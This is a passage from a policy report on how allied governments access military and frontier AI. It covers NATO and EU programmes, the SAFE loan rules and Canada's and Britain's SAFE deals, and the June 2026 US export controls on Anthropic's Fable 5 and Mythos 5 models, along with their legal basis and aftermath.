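Supporters can also argue from shared need, citing the submarine-hunting algorithm for the P-8A. New Zealand and South Korea fly P-8s and Canada has ordered them, so all three could eventually use the same software and contribute recordings from different waters. Japan is the country closest to joining Pillar II but the worst fit for the pillar's most convincing AI project, because it relies mainly on its own P-1 aircraft and would need a separate version. The existing members should first show that the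 algorithm works in routine service, then offer the other P-8 operators a finished version under licence in exchange for recordings.

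## NATO and European Union programmes and their terms for outside countries

NATO and the European Union (EU) both support military AI and set rules on who may take part. NATO's programmes are small because its members spend nearly all their defence money nationally. The EU has far more to lend, but borrowers must spend most of the money on European products. Canada has negotiated and paid for better terms. Britain also sought better terms but failed to secure them.

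### What NATO does with AI

NATO's oldest method is the standardisation agreement, or STANAG, a technical specification that members adopt at their own expense. STANAG 4586, for example, covers the messages between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft, so that one country's station can work with another's aircraft. AI is harder to standardise, since two models can use the same message format and still identify different things in the same picture. In 2022 NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first job was to write a certification standard based on the alliance's principles of responsible use.

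The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps start-ups adapt civilian technology for military use. It sets a problem and gives each company it chooses €100,000, training and access to test centres. Some companies continue to a second phase worth up to €300,000. That amount can pay for a prototype of a drone's navigation software, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

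The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund that 24 members backed with just over €1 billion, invests larger sums. One of its first investments, in 2024, was in Fractile, a British designer of chips for running large AI models. The United States, Canada and France did not join the fund, so a Canadian start-up can enter DIANA but cannot normally expect the fund to invest in it.

NATO came closest to buying frontier AI in March 2025, when its communications agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence, sensor reports and maps to help staff find targets and plan operations. NATO said the system's applications would include large language models, but did not name the models or publish the price. The agency bought the system six months after the requirement was stated, which is very fast for NATO. The purchase covers Allied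 Command Operations, the headquarters that run NATO's missions, so a member that wants Maven for its national forces has to buy its own. NATO has a separate agreement with OpenAI.

| Programme | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Each country, for its own equipment | Nobody owns a product; NATO issues the specification | Members, and partners for many of the standards |
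| DIANA | Member governments | The company, which also keeps all its shares | Companies from the 32 member countries |
| NATO Innovation Fund | The 24 members that invested | The company keeps its technology; the fund gets shares | Mainly companies from those 24 countries |
| Maven | NATO | Presumably Palantir, with NATO having a right to use it | NATO's own commands |

Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea are NATO partners. In 2024 they agreed with NATO on a set of joint projects, including one on AI, but partnership does not make their companies eligible for DIANA or the fund. South Korea wants a closer relationship. Lee (2026), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the country's ties with Europe will depend on more than selling weapons.

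### The European Defence Fund

The EU pays for joint military research and development through the European Defence Fund. A 2021 regulation set the fund's budget for 2021–2027 at €7.953 billion. The money goes to groups of companies and laboratories, normally with at least three members from three different countries. The members own what they develop, and the EU has no claim to it.

Under the 2021 rules, a company could receive money only if it was based in the EU, Norway or Iceland, had its executive management there and was not controlled by another country or by a company from another country. The regulation, as reproduced by Eurlexa, defines executive management as the body that sets a company's strategy and oversees its managers. An American AI developer's Paris subsidiary might have such a body, but it would still be American-controlled and would need guarantees approved by the French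 government. The European Parliament (2025) approved amendments to the regulation in December 2025 that, among other things, allow Ukraine to take part.

Companies from elsewhere can work on a project at their own expense, but no outside country may control or restrict the results. This makes it hard to build a funded project around American technical data, because the ITAR would still apply to the product. South Korea is not eligible for the fund, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *South Korea Wants to Be a NATO Partner, Not Just a Vendor*.

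### The SAFE loan scheme

Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is much larger and lends money for purchases. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (Council of the EU, 2025) allows the EU to lend its member states up to €150 billion, repayable over up to 45 years. Borrowers must normally buy jointly with at least one other member state, Ukraine, or a non-EU member of the European Economic Area such as Norway. Outside countries cannot borrow, but those with a security and defence partnership with the EU can join a purchase.

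The regulation divides equipment into two categories. The first includes ammunition, small drones and cyber. The second includes air defence, larger drones, electronic warfare and AI, and has an extra rule on control of the design. The main conditions for a defence product are these:

- **Location and control.** Contractors must be based and managed in the EU, the European Economic Area or Ukraine (the "European area" below). A foreign-owned company based in the EU can take part if it has passed investment screening or gives security guarantees.
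- **Foreign components.** Components from outside the European area may make up no more than 35 per cent of the estimated cost of the product's components.
- **Foreign subcontractors.** An outside subcontractor may have between 15 and 35 per cent of the contract's value if it was already working with the contractor on the product before the regulation took effect. Otherwise, the contractor must promise to study within two years whether a European input without foreign restrictions could replace it.
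- **Facilities.** Work on the contract must use facilities in the European area, unless the company has no readily available alternative there and using others would not harm EU security.
- **Control of the design, for the second category only.** The contractor must be able to decide on the product's design and later changes "without restrictions imposed by third countries". It must also have the legal authority to replace or remove any component that a foreign country restricts.

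SAFE has two 35 per cent limits, one on the cost of components and one on a subcontractor's share of the contract, though accounts of it often mention only one. The rules on subcontractors apply only to a company that supplies a critical input, receives at least 15 per cent of the contract's value and needs classified information to do the work.

Separate provisions cover "other products for defence purposes", meaning things armed forces need that are neither military equipment nor sensitive equipment or services involving classified information. Each government sets its own "appropriate" conditions for these products to protect EU security.

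### A product that depends on an American model

Suppose a German company sells two European armies a classified planning system for €40 million. The system sends queries to an American frontier model, which costs the company €4 million. For simplicity, assume that €4 million is also a tenth of the cost of the system's components.

The model is well within the 35 per cent limit on foreign components. Its developer receives less than 15 per cent of the contract, so the rules on subcontractors do not apply to it. AI is in the second category, however, so control of the design is the difficulty. On a plain reading of the regulation, the result depends mainly on whether the German company is free to replace the model.

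| How the product uses the model | Likely result under SAFE |
|---|---|
| Remote access, with a contract that lets the company change to another model | Eligible |
| A hosted copy that the company may remove but not modify | Probably eligible, since it can substitute the whole component |
| A system that the company has no right to separate from the American model | Not eligible |
| A model adapted with American military technical data | Doubtful, because the ITAR may restrict later changes |
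| A Chinese open-weight model | Doubtful, because SAFE bars components from countries that act against EU security interests |
| An ordinary subscription for unclassified office work | Possibly an "other product", for which the buying government sets the conditions |

An eligible system could still stop working overnight if the US government repeated its order of June 2026. The German company would have the legal right to install another model, but it would first have to find one, connect it and test it. SAFE gives armies some protection against being tied to a supplier for decades, which is the usual problem with aircraft and missiles, but much less against the sudden loss of a service.

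Cost is also a poor measure of how much a product depends on AI. The American model might perform most of the planning system's functions but account for only a tenth of the component cost, and an open-weight model might cost nothing. Under the regulation, the Commission could issue guidance on calculating the percentage. For AI, it would be more useful for buyers to require a tested backup model.

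The EU has argued about whether outside companies should be eligible since it began funding armaments. The ARES Group (2025), a European network of defence researchers, says the dispute recurs with every new programme, and that SAFE has added new elements to the eligibility rules. The rule on control of the design, known as "design authority", is the most likely to affect American software.

### Canada's agreement

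The EU can negotiate better terms with countries that have signed a security and defence partnership with it. Canada signed one on 23 June 2025. It then signed a SAFE agreement on 14 February 2026, becoming the first non-European country in the scheme, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's SAFE defence funding expands beyond Europe in landmark deal with Canada*. Defence Matters' *EU-Canada SAFE Agreement Opens Europe’s Rearmament Fund to Canadian Suppliers* reported that the agreement entered into force on 1 August.

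The Government of Canada's *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* lets Canadian components exceed 35 per cent of a product's component cost, provided at least 20 per cent comes from the European area. Components from other countries, including the United States, may not exceed the European share or 35 per cent, whichever is lower. A Canadian drone with the minimum 20 per cent European components could therefore have at most 20 per cent American components.

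Canada paid a first instalment of €7.5 million, plus €2.5 million towards administration, when the agreement began to apply. It also owes 15 per cent of the value of Canadian content in contracts that use the agreement, but nothing on a contract where more than 65 per cent of the content is European. If a Canadian company won a €100 million contract and passed €40 million of the work to European companies, Canada would owe 15 per cent of the remaining €60 million, or €9 million. The first instalment counts towards this, so with no other contracts Canada would pay another €1.5 million. The Government of Canada's *Agreement between the European Union and Canada*, an official explanation of the deal, says the contribution will support Ukraine's defence industry.

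For AI, Canadian contractors face the same rule on control of the design as European ones. But the agreement also lets buyers ask a Canadian company for assurances that it can "effectively benefit" from its control if it needs to. A buyer could therefore ask for a backup model, since a legal right to change models is of limited use without a replacement.

Canada also agreed not to add restrictions on moving Canadian products between member states once they have reached the EU, although it can still ask for assurances about their final use. A joint committee deals with problems, and each side can demand prompt consultations. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but contracts already signed continue until they are complete.

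### Britain's failed negotiations

Britain agreed its own partnership with the EU in May 2025 and then tried to negotiate entry to SAFE, but the talks failed over money. The EU reportedly asked for €6.5 billion and Britain offered a sum in the millions, according to the University of Surrey's *The CBE New Year’s Long Read* (2026). The Centre for European Reform's *EU-UK relations* (2026) describes the demand as an up-front payment of around a tenth of Britain's annual defence budget.

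A country paying Canada's rate of 15 per cent would owe €6.5 billion only if its companies supplied about €43 billion of content, more than a quarter of the total SAFE can lend. Britain has a much larger arms industry than Canada and would probably have won more contracts, so a higher payment was reasonable. But Britain would have paid before knowing whether its companies would win any work, whereas Canada mostly pays afterwards.

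On 1 December 2025 the British government told Parliament that it could not reach an agreement in the national interest. It said British companies could still supply up to 35 per cent of the content of SAFE contracts on the standard terms for outside countries (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Britain has since joined a different EU scheme, a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, says €60 billion of this is for defence spending in 2026 and 2027, with content rules similar to those of SAFE. An exception allows purchases from countries that have a security agreement with the EU and have substantially helped Ukraine. The UK government's *Prime Minister secures Ukraine defence deal backing British jobs and industry* (2026) announced on 13 July that British companies would have access to contracts under the loan. They can therefore sell software for Ukraine's forces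 under the loan on better terms than they can sell it to Poland's forces through SAFE.

In early November 2026 the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, was open to Britain joining a second version of SAFE, depending on its terms, according to B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien arbejder på styrket forsvarssamarbejde før topmøde* (2026). Modern Diplomacy's *Britain Has a Seat at Europe's Table* (2026) still described Britain as a third-country supplier on 19 November, the day before an EU–UK summit. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) calls security and defence a shared priority and says they are carrying out their existing partnership.

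The second call for SAFE loans, now under way, distributes what remains of the original €150 billion. As of 2 December, nine member states had asked for €12.1 billion of it, and the Commission expected to make a provisional allocation within two weeks, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026). A second version of SAFE would involve new money, which would need new legislation, and Britain would have to negotiate again.

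### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan both signed partnerships with the EU in November 2024, so either can negotiate a SAFE agreement. South Korea applied in September 2025. By the time of the EU–South Korea summit on 10 June 2026, only Canada had reached an agreement, and an EU official said member states had largely decided how to spend their loans, according to Startmag's *Defense, here is how South Korea will seek an agreement*. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, suggested South Korea might "theoretically" join a future European Defence Union, which does not yet exist.

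South Korean companies can still take part in SAFE projects within the 35 per cent limits, and European governments can buy from them with money from outside SAFE. Poland has ordered hundreds of South Korean tanks, howitzers and rocket launchers. An agreement would be worth more to a maker of complete weapons than to a small AI company, whose software might cost well under 35 per cent of the finished product anyway.

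Japan is at an earlier stage. Companies and officials from Japan and the EU held their first defence industry dialogue on 17 April 2026, according to EU Reporter's *EU-Japan Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026). *The 2nd Japan-EU Security and Defence Dialogue* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists cyber, space and maritime security among the subjects of a government-level meeting on 14 May, but does not list AI. The Korea Economic Institute says Japan lifted its restrictions on exporting lethal arms earlier in the year, which gives Japanese companies more to sell if the two sides negotiate.

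| Country | Partnership with the EU | Position on SAFE | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | June 2025 | Agreement in force since 1 August 2026 | €10 million at the start, then 15 per cent of Canadian content in some contracts |
| Britain | May 2025 | Talks failed in late 2025; standard terms for outside countries | None; the EU reportedly asked for €6.5 billion |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Applied in September 2025; no agreement by June 2026 | None |
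| Japan | November 2024 | No agreement by June 2026 | None |

### European agreements and American licences

The EU admits a country to SAFE by agreement, and the country pays to take part, whereas the United States approves individual companies through licences and the authorised-user scheme. A Canadian-owned company can compete for SAFE contracts without individual EU approval, although its staff need clearances for classified work.

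Section 126.7 lets approved companies receive American technology, whereas the SAFE agreement helps Canadian companies sell in Europe but gives Canada no right to European technology or models. It does give Canada a joint committee, a notice period and protection for existing contracts, none of which Canada has under the US NTIB.

A company that works with both the United States and the European Union has to meet both sets of rules, which can conflict. If a Canadian company builds American technical data into a surveillance system, the ITAR restrictions on that data may disqualify the system from SAFE, because the company cannot freely change the design. It could keep separate European and American versions, as Saber Astronautics does with its code.

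The EU justifies European preference by arguing that armed forces need to use and change their equipment without asking a foreign government. The SAFE regulation cites the threat from Russia and a need for Europe to "act and deal autonomously". Its rule on control of the design applies mainly to technologies that are not widely available in the EU and are hard to replace. Frontier AI fits that description well, and the June cut-off gave Europeans a concrete reason for concern. Large, predictable orders could also help European AI companies grow.

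Critics reply that these preferences split the allied market, which duplicates costs and can leave armies with incompatible systems. The Centre for European Reform argues that Britain's exclusion may benefit some companies in the EU but weakens European defence as a whole. Chatham House's *The UK will not join the EU’s new defence fund* (2025) recommends that the two sides reopen the talks so that Britain can join later funding rounds.

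The autonomy argument is convincing for American frontier models but much weaker for British software. The talks with Britain broke down over the size of the payment, and keeping British companies to the standard limits does not reduce Europe's dependence on American models. It may increase that dependence, since a European contractor that wants an alternative to an American AI application has fewer allied suppliers to choose from.

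## United States export controls on AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including citizens of America's closest allies, from using two of Anthropic's AI models without a licence. It lifted the controls 18 days later. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as something it could license, or the use of one over the internet as an export. No court has ruled on whether the department had the power to impose the controls, and the department has said it could reimpose them.

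### Chips, weights and remote use before 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), has controlled AI mainly by controlling hardware. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its stated aim was to keep American technology from advancing China's military modernisation and surveillance (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that, since November 2023, a licence has also been required to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if they operate elsewhere.

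In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule revised the chip controls and added the first control on model weights, which applied to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. These weights were given their own export classification, 4E091. According to ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the bureau also told cloud companies to treat requests from certain foreign customers to rent computers for training such a model as a warning sign.

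The diffusion rule made some countries eligible for easier terms on chips, and JD Supra lists Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says industry and allied governments had protested against the diffusion rule. The classification for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

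Remote use was even less restricted. In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software hosted on an American server. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a foreign customer's use of the software was not an export, provided the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Companies selling access to AI models relied on the same reasoning.

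### The June 2026 controls

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also required federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, with a deadline in August.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against uses such as finding software vulnerabilities, and gave a limited group of users access to Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, then reported a way to get round some of Fable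 5's safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and can send them without first publishing a general rule. This one required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. In it, the department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

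The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, because the EAR can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Some users may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their coding tools or customer systems automatically sent requests to the model. A defence contractor would have had to check its suppliers' software too.

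Opposition grew quickly. By 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the evidence, the legal authority and the conditions for ending the restrictions.

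The department partly eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a department-approved list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under control. Mythos 5 returned first although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, presumably because the government could check who would use it.

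OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on the same day, at the government's request. At first, only a small group of government-approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". No export order against OpenAI was reported. An informal request was enough to keep most foreign and American customers from getting the model.

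The Commerce Department ended the controls on both Claude models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

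Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations approved by the federal government, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The export controls on Mythos 5 had also ended, so an arrangement between the company and the government apparently still excluded allies, who had no licence requirement to challenge.

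### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the fullest public analysis of the 12 June letter, says the letter relied on two provisions.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House members said the same section requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before identifying a technology as emerging. They asked whether it had done so for the models, and on what basis it could skip those steps. The department could argue that an "interim" control is meant for cases too urgent for the full process, but that would make the procedural requirement easy to avoid.

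Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern, but says there was no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. A risk of diversion to Russia could justify checks on a reseller in a third country, but it is much harder to see how it justified stopping Anthropic's Canadian employees from using the model at work.

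Even if the department had authority to act urgently, it still needed an item it could control and an export it could license. The export statute defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else. Engineering drawings for a controlled radar meet that definition because a manufacturer needs them to build the radar. The letter did not identify any product that required Claude for its development, production or use. The EAR definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before models like Claude existed.

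The diffusion rule had avoided part of this problem by controlling weights, which are files that a company can copy and send abroad. Mayer Brown says that if the June letter controlled the models themselves, it was the first time the department had done so.

The letter changed the treatment of remote access even more clearly. Suppose an analyst in Canberra asks Fable 5 to check some software. The question goes to an American server, which sends back an answer, and the model's weights stay on the server. Under the bureau's earlier advice, the analyst has used a service and no software has been exported, but under the letter, Anthropic has released controlled technology to a foreign person. The bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry had relied on, were still on its website at the end of June.

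If the department applied the letter's reasoning generally, it could require licences for many cloud services, especially cybersecurity tools. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the bureau was concerned only with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. That would be easier to defend, but the letter restricted all foreign use of the two models, including for tasks unrelated to hacking.

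### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to AI models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. These were serious objections, given the bureau's past advice, but Legion dropped the case once access returned, before the court ruled on them. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments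 on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI still face the threat of "arbitrary disruption".

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the commerce secretary determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

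Supporters presented the bill mainly as a way to stop adversaries from renting chips they could not buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement published during the June controls, describes remote access as a "dangerous loophole". The bill weakens the department's position, because Congress would hardly need to grant this power if the department already had it. But even if the bill passed, the department would still have to show that an AI model is a controlled item for the June letter to be valid.

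The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate then referred it to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it as still in committee. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The House text does not exempt allies, so they would depend on how the department used its discretion.

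### Why allies had no protection

The June letter applied equally to a Russian intelligence officer and a British civil servant. Export controls usually distinguish between countries, as the diffusion rule did. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

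Allied users had no defence agreement to rely on, for several reasons:

- The Section 126.7 exemption applies only to the ITAR, and the June letter used the EAR.
- The NTIB does not require Washington to supply or consult its other members.
- AUKUS Pillar II covers joint projects, and Fable 5 was not part of one.
- Information-security agreements do not oblige either side to share anything.
- The EU's rules on control of the design cannot make the US government issue a licence.

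A contract with Anthropic could not have solved the problem either, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An ally with a copy of the weights on its own computers might have been able to keep using it, but the letter's restriction on transfers within a country could have prevented the ally from passing the copy to another organisation.

### The security case and Anthropic's objection

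The government based its argument on what the underlying model can do. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, and had given it only to a small group. If someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, some of those abilities might be available to anyone with an account, including foreign intelligence services. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Administration officials also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's report, according to Axios.

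Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It described the reported method as narrow and said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

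Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and its earlier warnings made its position awkward. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the US Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk, so some observers saw the export order as further punishment.

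The public evidence supports temporary caution better than it supports the order. A serious bypass in a model used by hundreds of millions of people could justify a short suspension while the company investigated. But nationality is a poor test for this danger, since a foreign agent can use an American's account, and many of the people who lost access were defending allied networks. The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not apply the nationality test and so cut off all users. The government has not shown publicly that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models it did not restrict, and Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concern.

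### What applies to new models now

In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule on remote access to computing power, which does not cover the use of AI models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the classification for model weights.

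| What a foreign customer receives | Before June 2026 | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence needed for China and some other destinations | Licence also needed for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States |
| Remote use of chips in a data centre | Generally no licence | Supplying the data centre's chips needs a licence if it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries |
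| Weights of an advanced closed model | A classification from 2025 that the bureau did not enforce | No separate classification |
| Remote use of an AI model | Not an export, according to the bureau's advice | No general licence requirement, though the department could send another is-informed letter |

The chip rule makes the chip exporter responsible if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted company, but it still does not treat all remote access as an export. An Australian data centre could therefore have trouble getting chips if it planned to rent much of its capacity to a Chinese company, but serving the Australian navy would not cause that trouble. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

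The main process for new models is the voluntary one in the June executive order. AP reported on 1 July that the framework was not yet fully developed, a month before agencies were due to have a formal process for assessing cyber capabilities. Anthropic has made additional commitments covering its future models. OpenAI said in June that it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for releases. None of these arrangements gives an allied government a right to be consulted or to keep its access.

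Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish technical thresholds for models of concern, using an existing temporary export classification for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence. Allied governments would also have specific thresholds to seek an exemption from, which they did not have on the evening of 12 June.

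## How allied governments obtain frontier models

Allied governments had better access to American frontier models in November 2026 than at the end of June. OpenAI was supplying NATO's core institutions, and British officials had regained access to unreleased models after a block in September. But allied governments still need an American company to agree to supply them and the US government to allow it, and either can reverse its decision.

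### The four channels

| Channel | Who decides | What the ally gets | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company programme for restricted models | The company chooses or vets the users, and the US government can object | Remote use of a model that the public cannot have, mostly for cyber defence | The company removes the user, or Washington tells it to |
| Testing by a government institute | The company, usually under a memorandum, and the US government can object | Early use of a model, to look for dangers before release | In the same ways, or the company launches its next model without inviting the institute |
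| Commercial contract | The company, or a cloud provider that resells its models | Remote use of models on general sale | The contract expires, the user breaks its terms, or a US order overrides it |
| Copy on the government's own computers | The company, and the US government if it restricts the weights | One version of the model, inside a secure network | The copy keeps running, but the company stops supplying new versions |

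Anthropic shares its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, which began with the US government and a few companies, most of them American, and later expanded to institutions in fifteen countries. Australian organisations gained access only in later rounds, according to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre. One was the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, which negotiated access to look for vulnerabilities, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. The same article mentions reports that the directorate's American counterpart, the National Security Agency, was using Mythos to attack foreign adversaries.

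OpenAI gives more organisations access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that allied agencies can apply to join rather than waiting to be chosen. The programme is based on the idea that access should widen with "trust, validation, and safeguards", according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), the company contrasted this approach with restricting such tools to "a very small group of approved partners", presumably a reference to Anthropic.

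A second American supplier protects an ally well against one company's refusal, but much less against a refusal by the US government. Having two suppliers helped vetted users in June. On 22 June, while Anthropic's newest models were still under export control, OpenAI released a more capable and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI limited its next general model at the government's request.

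Some governments have memoranda with AI companies as well. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit the company to deploying AI within government. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Merchant considers the British memoranda stronger, but says even they only partly deal with supplying models for secure government work.

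### European requests and the summits of June and July

European governments wanted Mythos because of its results in the United States. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours in one US government test. EU institutions openly asked for access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies can have any capability their adversaries have if they move first. However, allies cannot move first with a restricted American model unless they are given permission to use it.

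In mid-June, less than a week after the cut-off, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The value of such a scheme depends on who approves the partners. An ally would have some control over access if it could approve its own agencies and companies, but if Washington approved them all, the scheme would be closer to an export licence.

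The US government's list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). All were American, so the G7 discussion had not yet helped any ally.

Two days before NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention access to AI and leave the argument to private conversations. NATO was an awkward place to settle it because the alliance does not own a frontier model and cannot issue an American export licence. A member that wanted Mythos still had to ask Anthropic and the US government.

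### The block on British testers

In September 2026 the White House ordered American AI companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed the order. The AI Security Institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. This account comes from *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which relies on reports in The Telegraph and The Guardian and does not say what legal power the White House used or why it acted.

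Britain was probably the ally best placed to avoid the block. It had memoranda with all three companies, its institute had helped find weaknesses in their models, and in the same month it announced a new defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. These ties did not prevent the block, though they may have helped end it within six weeks. A government with less to offer, or without a minister US officials would listen to, might have waited longer.

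Losing test access matters for defence, though it is less visible than losing a working system. The institute studies models before their public release, which gives the British government some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. If testing stops for a month while companies keep releasing models, that warning may come too late to be useful.

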